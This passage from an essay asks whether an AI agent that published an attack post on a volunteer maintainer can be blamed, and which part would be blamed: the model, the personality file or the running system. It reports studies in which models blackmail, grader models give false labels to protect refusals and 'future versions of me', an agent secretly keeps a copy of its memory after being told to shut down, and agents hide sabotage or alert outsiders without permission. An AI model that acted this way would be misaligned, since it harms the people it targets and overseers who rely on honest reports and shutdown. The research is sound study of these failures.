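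A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant faced no temptation, produced a similar improvement. In these conversations, a user described an ethical problem of his own and the assistant gave him careful advice. The model could not have learned a narrow rule about leaving executives' affairs alone from them. Something more general must have carried over from advising other people to its own actions, as we would expect if the model had got better at recognising moral reasons.

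Kutasov and colleagues think that at least part of what carried over was a character. In their view, when a model's safety training does not cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of "a dramatic story" and continues it with the behavior its training makes likely for an AI in such a story. Much of the training text about AIs is science fiction, in which they often behave badly. So the researchers trained an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles and invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. Its blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%.

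In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This result is harder to explain as sensitivity to moral reasons, because the AI's name doesn't matter to the patients who need the research. MJ Rathbun also had its own name and character, so if its model had this weakness, the safety training may have had less effect on its behaviour.

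A model's good conduct can also be limited to situations like those it trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on scenarios like the blackmail test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Judged only on the blackmail scenario, the two models would have seemed about equally trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a model on situations unlike those in its training.

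### Moral judgement on paper

Other researchers ask models for moral judgements instead of observing their behaviour. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, used stories from earlier studies of people. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health, for instance by drinking heavily. The researchers asked twelve models, some both with and without extended reasoning, how responsible he was for his drinking. The models' answers averaged 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.42 for people.

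Most people would give the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to allocate it at random. This may be consistent with the models' judgments of responsibility, because they also answered that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney according to the patients' behaviour. Someone may think a climber was reckless and still believe that the rescue team shouldn't leave him until last. With extended reasoning turned on, the models' answers moved closer to people's on who was responsible but, if anything, further from them on who should get the kidney. This suggests that the disagreement over the kidney isn't a mistake that more reasoning would correct.

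The models also judged the patient much less responsible if he had been unaware of the risk and had no access to information about it. This affected their judgements more than it affected people's, so the models applied the knowledge condition more strictly than most people do. This is good evidence for the first check, at least for judgements about other people.

The second check gave a less clear result. Models were less willing to say that the patient was at "fault" for missing out on the kidney than that he was "responsible" for it, while people did not make this distinction. The change of wording may be relevant, because the two words can mean different things. A shopkeeper, for example, can be responsible for a late delivery that was not her fault. The researchers also asked each model to answer as a study participant would, so the answers may partly reflect the model's prediction of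 how a typical participant would answer.

The wording of a prompt also affects which moral considerations a model mentions. Cooper and Velásquez gave four models everyday dilemmas and told them to think step by step. In 15–31% of answers, depending on the model, the reasoning named at most one person with something at stake. When the prompt told the models to list everyone affected, consider the consequences for each and say what was uncertain, that share fell to about 1% or less. In one dilemma, a project manager has to decide what to do when an important colleague falls ill. The model mentioned only the colleague when given the step-by-step prompt, but also considered the rest of the team, the customers and others when given the longer one.

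The model was able to consider the customers all along. But nobody reminded MJ Rathbun to consider Shambaugh's interests before it wrote about him. A model may be able to explain, when asked, why a post would be unfair to a volunteer, and still write the post without considering the volunteer's interests.

An agent can also act differently when given the same facts in the same words. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asks an agent to help him close his business and hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered or created misleading records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it deleted the payment from a spreadsheet but then refused to rewrite the board minutes. In others it recognised the fraud and refused to continue, or warned the investors without permission. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

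People are inconsistent too, and many of us might prove less reliable than we think if we could be observed facing the same choice twenty times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Reasons-responsiveness depends on whether GPT-5.5 would tamper less often if the fraud would hurt the investors more. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they found their scenarios by looking for failures in particular models. They propose that researchers build fixed, shared versions of the scenarios that don't favour any one developer.

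### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The best evidence that a model's stated reason can help cause what it does comes from another experiment in the same follow-up. Developers often use one model to grade another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts to grade, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models only had to label whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions. It hadn't, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

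The researchers then varied one sentence about how the labels would be used. In one version, developers would train future models not to behave as in transcripts labelled "non-compliant", so an honest label would discourage such refusals. In another, developers would train them not to behave as in transcripts labelled "compliant", so an honest label would protect the refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases in the first version and 3.3% in the second. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%.

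The graders' reasoning fitted this pattern. One Claude model wrote that an honest label would push future models towards "blindly obeying operators", even those who wanted help with mass surveillance. The experiment shows that this consequence influenced the labels. The graders' stated reasons also changed when the causes did. When the researchers removed the sentence about training, some graders still gave wrong labels, but in the cases the researchers inspected, they justified them differently, for example by saying that a refusal could count as obeying a higher instruction.

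It is less certain that the reason was moral. Every transcript showed a Claude model, and in some of its reasoning Opus 4.8 treated the label as a threat to "future versions of me". A grader trying to protect other Claude models would have behaved in much the same way. Researchers could test this with transcripts in which a Claude model refuses for a silly reason, such as disliking the file names. A grader acting out of concern about surveillance would have no motive to protect that refusal.

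Models from other companies gave the wrong label much less often (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so these rates are weak evidence of how other models would behave when their own values were at stake.

The graders also did wrong for a good cause, giving false labels when they could have refused to label the transcripts. In one version, the researchers gave them an explicit option to decline. Most Claude graders then declined most of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false label in 26.7% of cases. If it was acting on a moral reason, it did so by deceiving people who were relying on it.

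In other cases, a model's explanation leaves out the real cause. Sutradhar and Roger trained small models on documents about thousands of invented facts, so that the models would treat any statement in a certain part of the prompt as true. In one example, the statement was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user pointed out that, according to Apple's website, the company began in California in 1976, the model replied that people were confused because of a rebranding in 2006. The rebranding never happened, and the model had answered as it did because of the statement in its prompt.

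The original model nearly always mentioned the prompt when it went along with such a statement. The researchers then rewarded some models for using the statement without saying where it came from, and those models mentioned the prompt less often. They did this deliberately, but a developer could accidentally do something similar by rewarding explanations that sound knowledgeable. Training can therefore make a model's explanations less truthful while the cause they omit still influences its answers.

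Models' reports about themselves are also mixed evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that experimental models that gave better answers about their values also tended to do better on the blackmail test, so the answers predicted conduct to some extent. However, the models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

An agent can also misdescribe what it is doing as it acts. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Opus 4.5 believed that a company was publishing a misleading safety result. It told a frightened employee, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower." But it had already given her evidence that she would not have found herself, and it later drafted the question that she posted to outsiders. The statement may have been sincere, since a person might say the same thing and mean it while putting pressure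 on a colleague. Still, the example shows why an agent's description of its motives needs checking against its actions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a more accurate account after it secretly undermined an experiment it objected to. When the project lead asked direct questions, it admitted that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection, which matched its earlier written reasoning. But if the software keeps that reasoning in the document it sends back to the model, the model can write an accurate confession by summarising the document, as could a stranger who read it. The same doubt applies to MJ Rathbun's log.

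### Wrongdoing or a familiar kind of angry post

The blackmail experiments suggest that an agent can correctly call an act wrong and do it anyway. If MJ Rathbun did that, the attack looks like a violation of a moral standard it knew. Its model could very probably have said, if asked, that inventing details about a volunteer is unfair.

But there is less evidence that the agent had this standard in mind than there is for the models that blackmailed Kyle, which called the act blackmail before they did it. MJ Rathbun's log contains no doubts about whether the post was fair, and the agent apologised only after people had criticised it. The published records are equally consistent with the agent knowing the standard and ignoring it, and with the standard never occurring to it.

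The imitation explanation is that the agent was continuing a kind of text that was common in its training data. Programmers have often written angry posts about projects that rejected them, and these posts tend to have a talented outsider, a jealous gatekeeper and a call to fight back. MJ Rathbun had just had its code rejected, and its personality file described a proud character who didn't back down. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models continue dramatic stories, attacking the gatekeeper was a natural way to continue this one.

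The post's anger is compatible with this explanation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. The research paper behind it, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A representation of anger could help a model write a convincing angry post even if nothing in the model is angry, just as a calm novelist uses what she knows about anger to write a quarrel.

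Readers are also quick to see a mind behind such a post. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. They suggest that language has a similar effect, which they call linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Coherent text that expresses emotion and refers to its author gives a strong impression of somebody who means it, whether or not the evidence supports that impression. They add that such an impression isn't necessarily wrong.

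Even if the agent was imitating, it might still have been able to act on moral reasons. Suppose a boy who learned to argue by copying his older brother insults a teacher in his brother's words. He may still be able to see that the words are unfair and stop. The imitation explanation weakens the case for blame only if the agent would have kept imitating no matter what it learned about Shambaugh.

Lynch and colleagues wrote one simulation inspired by the attack, but it was about a shutdown rather than a rejection. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. Instead, it copied its memory to a public page, and when the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another one. The secrecy suggests that it expected the operator to object. But an agent can expect an objection without understanding what is wrong, as a dog does when it waits for its owner to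 leave the room before getting on the sofa.

### An experiment on the same agent

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by restarting the agent from just before it wrote the post, in a closed copy of GitHub with an invented maintainer so that nobody gets hurt. They could then change the moral facts and the style of the story one at a time.

| Change before the agent writes its post | Expected result if it acts on moral reasons | Expected result if it is continuing a familiar story |
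|---|---|---|
| A plain note shows that one of its accusations is false | It drops the accusation | It often keeps the accusation |
| A plain note says that a beginner has already started on the reserved task | It attacks less often | It attacks about as often |
| The personality file gives the same instructions in dull language | It attacks about as often | It attacks less often |
| The agent has a different name | It attacks about as often | The rate may change |

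The changes in the moral facts should be as undramatic as possible. If the maintainer told the agent that he hated all machines, an increase in attacks would prove little, because the remark would give the agent a real grievance and also make a better story, and either could explain the increase.

Researchers could also use the reversal from the labelling experiment. MJ Rathbun appears, from its log, to have published the post to put pressure on the maintainer. Suppose its notes included a rule that the project permanently bans anyone who criticises a maintainer in public. An agent that wanted its code accepted should then attack less often. If it attacked just as often and still wrote that it was trying to get its code accepted, it would probably not be attacking for that reason.

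Researchers could test whether the agent knew the standard by stopping some copies of it just before publication and asking whether the draft was fair. They would have to let other copies continue uninterrupted, because asking might prevent the attack. If most of the questioned copies called the draft unfair and most of the uninterrupted copies published it, the agent would have the relevant moral knowledge but fail to use it without prompting. That would be closer to negligence than to malice. It would be closer to malice if the uninterrupted copies wrote in their reasoning that the draft was unfair, published it anyway, and attacked less often when the maintainer had more to lose.

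More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the agent attacks. If it attacked in 5 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, which is too wide a range to detect most of the effects in the table. With 50 attacks in 200 runs, the range would be about 20% to 31%.

The researchers' choice of model would also matter. A newer model's training data may include accounts of MJ Rathbun, which could let it identify the scenario as a test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. When Cooper and Velásquez retested one of their models a day after their main experiment, it no longer showed the weaknesses they had measured, probably because the provider had updated it.

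Both the note about the beginner and the duller personality file might well make attacks less common. In that case, the agent would respond to moral reasons, but how much weight it gave them would depend on the personality somebody had written for it.

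## What exactly would be blamed: model, personality file or running system

If researchers restarted MJ Rathbun with another name or a duller personality file, they might no longer be testing MJ Rathbun. The same doubt applies to blame, because whatever is blamed must have done the act and, on many views, must still exist to answer for it.

When a person does something wrong, it is usually easy to tell whom to blame. If a waiter insults a customer on Monday, the man who comes to work on Tuesday has the same body, remembers the insult, and probably still has the temper that led to it. An AI agent's abilities, memories and character come from different places. MJ Rathbun's abilities came from whichever company's language model the operator was using at the time, and its memories and character came from files that he and the agent could both edit. The operator has apparently shut the agent down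 since, so the right target of blame may no longer exist.

The personality file that Shambaugh reproduced tells the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that its files are "how you persist". The engineering paper *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) similarly treats an agent's identity, memory and code as the agent and the model as a replaceable part, but only as a working definition that implies nothing about personhood. *The Artificial Self* lists six things an AI's "I" might refer to, including the trained model, a single conversation, a character, and a model together with its tools and memory, and argues that several are coherent choices.

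### The trained model

A trained model generated every word of the post, so a model was certainly among its causes. It is less clear which model, because the operator may have switched models partway through. One could have researched Shambaugh and another written about him.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are not talking to the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and its behavior varies so much between conversations that no single character fits it. The last reason matters most for blame. While MJ Rathbun was attacking Shambaugh, a volunteer, the same model was probably helping thousands of other people write polite emails, so it seems odd to say that the model despised him.

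But the good experiences of those other users do not clear the model of blame. A model can have a lasting tendency to attack people who obstruct it that shows only in unusual conditions, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Some evidence suggests that the model matters more than the character it is playing. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two characters running on one model were asked how to give a friend honest feedback on a weak novel. They sounded very different but gave much the same advice.

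Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network and gave its agents the characters of real agents from Moltbook. With four different models running the agents, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the character explained 5.6%. But the characters consisted of little more than a short biography and a few old posts, and popularity does not directly measure ill will.

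A model's lasting tendencies could at most make it callous in general. The model had no attitude towards Shambaugh in particular before the session started, and the session did not change it. To correct the model, its developer would have to retrain it, which would change it for every user. Retraining also alters the numbers that make up the model, so a thorough correction might replace the model being blamed with a successor instead of reforming it.

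### The running session

Chalmers thinks we talk to something he calls a thread, which exists only as long as a conversation continues. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a thread is a series of steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can therefore survive a change of model. Successive steps may also run on computers in different states, but Chalmers does not think this makes the thread less real. The blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which we count as one cart even though it also depends on machines around the world.

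Beckmann and Butlin take a different view of changes of model. As a model works through a text, it stores the results of its calculations about each word and uses them in later steps. In one experiment, researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line, and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches from one model to another probably contains two minds in succession.

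Jonathan Birch thinks so little connects each step of a model's processing to the next that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the results the model stores from earlier steps carry forward far more information than the transcript does.

If the operator switched models between the research and the writing, Chalmers could still say that one agent did both. Beckmann and Butlin would say that one mind collected the material and another used it, so neither carried out the whole attack.

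If a single session with a single model did everything, that session is the best candidate for what carried out the attack. It would have searched, written and published in one connected series of steps, and any plan to pressure Shambaugh would have existed there. But the session ended, and later sessions had only the information in the files.

A later session of MJ Rathbun is partly like a man who causes a crash and loses all memory of it. He can learn from the police what he did, and many of us would still blame him. But he still has the brain and driving habits that led to the crash, while the later session might share only some notes with the one that attacked Shambaugh.

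Chalmers compares language models with characters in the television series *Severance* whose memories of work are completely separated from their memories of home. He asks whether each of them is one person or two, and leans towards the view that memory and other psychological connections matter more than the body. On that view, it would be unfair to blame a woman at home for what she did at work. It would also be unfair to blame a later session for what an earlier one did, unless the notes connected the two closely enough. Notes are a weak connection, because anyone can read them. A biographer can learn from a dead politician's diary what he did and why without sharing his guilt.

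Blame can reach a session only while it is running. Someone who replied to MJ Rathbun's comment a few hours later may have been addressing a new session that had read about the quarrel.

### The character

Readers who were angry with MJ Rathbun were mostly angry with a character, the proud programmer who would not back down. The character's attitudes are easier to recognise than those of any other part of the software, and the character persisted from one session to the next, but it is doubtful whether a character can act.

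In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) compares a chatbot's character to a guitarist's style. Listeners can recognise a solo as typical of David Gilmour even if somebody else is playing it. Similarly, Loi argues, one character can appear in different systems, and a system can survive a change of character. If a busker plays a terrible solo in Gilmour's style, we blame the busker, not Gilmour. MJ Rathbun's personality file is now public, so a hundred other people could load it and get agents with roughly the same character, none of which had attacked Shambaugh.

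Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that some characters are minds. Researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to stable personas, such as the helpful assistant and an "evil" persona that can appear after narrow training on bad code. Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that each stretch of a conversation with a single active persona is a separate mind. On that view, if MJ Rathbun drifted from helpful to hostile during the session, only the hostile mind would have made the attack.

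The main difficulty for this view is the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. We usually think he was the same man with an injury, although his friends said he was "no longer Gage". If he had insulted a colleague afterwards, we might have excused him, but we would not have said that somebody else did it. Gage also kept his memories, just as a hostile persona would have access to everything the helpful one had planned.

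It is also uncertain whether MJ Rathbun's character went deep enough to count as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles. They cite research in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers had pushed further into the character did not refuse them. MJ Rathbun's one-page personality file may have created only a role.

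A character can disappear while the agent keeps running. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on a customised version of OpenClaw, began referring to Paul as somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) found that the software had kept the conversation history but stopped sending the model the description of Paul. When he recreated the fault, something went wrong in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the description every time. Some of the faulty sessions seemed to recover after a user corrected them. But when he asked who was speaking in 18 of these, the model answered as Paul in only one and identified itself as Claude in the rest. Nobody has reported this fault in MJ Rathbun, but a post under an agent's name evidently doesn't prove that the model was still playing the character.

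The character is the easiest part of the agent to correct, but someone else can make the correction, whereas a person who reforms usually does some of the work himself. MJ Rathbun wrote of its personality file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) uses neurological cases to argue that human identity survives damage because it depends on several things, while an agent's identity depends on a single memory store. One edit can therefore change an agent more completely than a brain injury like Phineas Gage's or ordinary amnesia changes a person.

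### The system and its operator

The model, the files, the accounts and the operator together certainly carried out the attack, since they include everything on MJ Rathbun's side that contributed to it. In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots, which also act together with people, exercise a kind of agency, but as junior partners in the collaboration. In his view, the people are responsible for what they and the machine do together because they set the goals, supervise the machine and can stop or update it.

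Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people by asking questions such as who supervises the machine, who can stop it and whose preferences it follows. MJ Rathbun's operator could supervise and stop the agent, but he may have written only part of its personality file, so it is less clear whose preferences the agent followed.

Acting together usually involves sharing a goal, as when two people carry a piano downstairs. The operator and his agent arguably shared the goal of getting code accepted, but by his account he knew nothing about the attack until afterwards. Their relationship was more like that of a politician and an aide who has the password to her social media account. If the aide posts an insult, it comes from the politician's office, and she may be at fault for not checking his posts, but the contempt is the aide's. Likewise, the attack can belong to the partnership even if the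 operator felt no hostility towards Shambaugh.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog imagined a closer partnership between operator and agent, in which the operator used MJ Rathbun as a mask, identified with the character and took the rejection personally. In that case the contempt in the attack would have been the operator's own. The commenter had no direct evidence for this, but thought it would explain why the attack was so unlike the agent's other posts.

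A company is the best model for how such a system could last. It can replace every employee and still owe an apology for what it did ten years ago. This is easier to explain if a group can be an agent in its own right, as List argues. But employees usually leave a few at a time, and newcomers learn from those who stay. Changing an agent's model is more like replacing the whole staff overnight and giving the new employees the old staff handbook.

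Correcting the whole system would have meant getting the operator to take the post down, change the personality file and approve future posts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls an identity "thin" if it only connects an AI's actions to the people behind it. That might be enough for a court, but a thin identity makes the agent part of what the operator has to answer for, not a second party that deserves blame of its own.

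### The same files in a different model

Suppose MJ Rathbun apologises on Wednesday. That night the operator loads the same personality file, notes and passwords into another company's model. On Thursday the new model starts work under the same name, with the attack still online.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested a similar change in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They gave three models the same description of an office assistant that always follows the rules, and the same three memories of refusing to cut corners. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then placed it in such a conflict. In every run, all three models' answers predicted strong compliance. Under pressure, Gemma made the compliant choice in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%.

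Gemma differed from each of the others by more than chance would easily explain, though only just for DeepSeek. When the researchers removed the description and the memories, Gemma's compliance fell to 91.2%, while the other two models' compliance hardly changed, so the files mainly affected Gemma. Adding a note that the agent's identity and values had survived an update made no clear difference.

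These effects are small, and the models chose from a list of options rather than acting freely. Still, the effects suggest that Thursday's agent might readily repeat Wednesday's apology and then behave differently from the agent that wrote it.

Whether the apology binds Thursday's agent depends on what the apology would require it to do. A new shop manager who finds her predecessor's written promise of a refund should honour it, even though she never wronged the customer. Thursday's agent has the apology in its notes, uses the same name and can delete the post. If it can respond to moral reasons at all, it has a good reason to delete the post. But while the customer can go back to the same manager if she refuses the refund, *The Artificial Self* asks how anyone could hold an AI to a promise, since people can copy it or return it to an earlier state.

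Shambaugh could not fairly resent Thursday's agent for writing the post, just as the customer could not fairly resent the new manager for her predecessor's rudeness. If it can be fair to resent an AI agent at all, he could resent this one for reading the apology and leaving the post up. Chalmers might say that the original agent would still have been there if the software had passed the whole conversation to the new model, but it passed only a few notes, which are a much weaker link.

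The operator could also load the files into two models at once. Both would have an equal claim to be MJ Rathbun, but they could not both be the single agent that attacked Shambaugh. Either could still delete the post, so a successor can inherit a duty to repair the harm even if it isn't guilty of the attack.

### When blame needs a lasting target

Attributability requires only an act and the attitudes it expressed at the time. If the session that wrote the post was callous, that remains true after the session ends, and people can still protest against what it did.

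Answerability is harder to satisfy after a session has ended. A later session could read the log and defend the attack in the first person, but it would be reconstructing reasons that it may never have had. The man with amnesia has the same problem when someone asks why he overtook, although his present attitude to risk may still be good evidence of his reasons.

Holding someone accountable involves demanding that they accept the complaint and change, so the target of blame has to last. Philosophers disagree about how much of it must last. Andrew Khoury and Benjamin Matheson argued in 2018 that someone can remain the same person yet become less blameworthy as she loses the psychological features connected with what she did. On their view, a new model and a rewritten personality file could make an agent less blameworthy even if it was still MJ Rathbun. Those who think blameworthiness never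 fades would have to decide whether the agent had survived the changes before blaming it.

If Khoury and Matheson are right, an operator could clear his agent of blame in an afternoon by changing its model and editing its files. People rarely change that much without years of effort, and those they have hurt can still confront them in the meantime. The operator remains the same person after he changes the agent.
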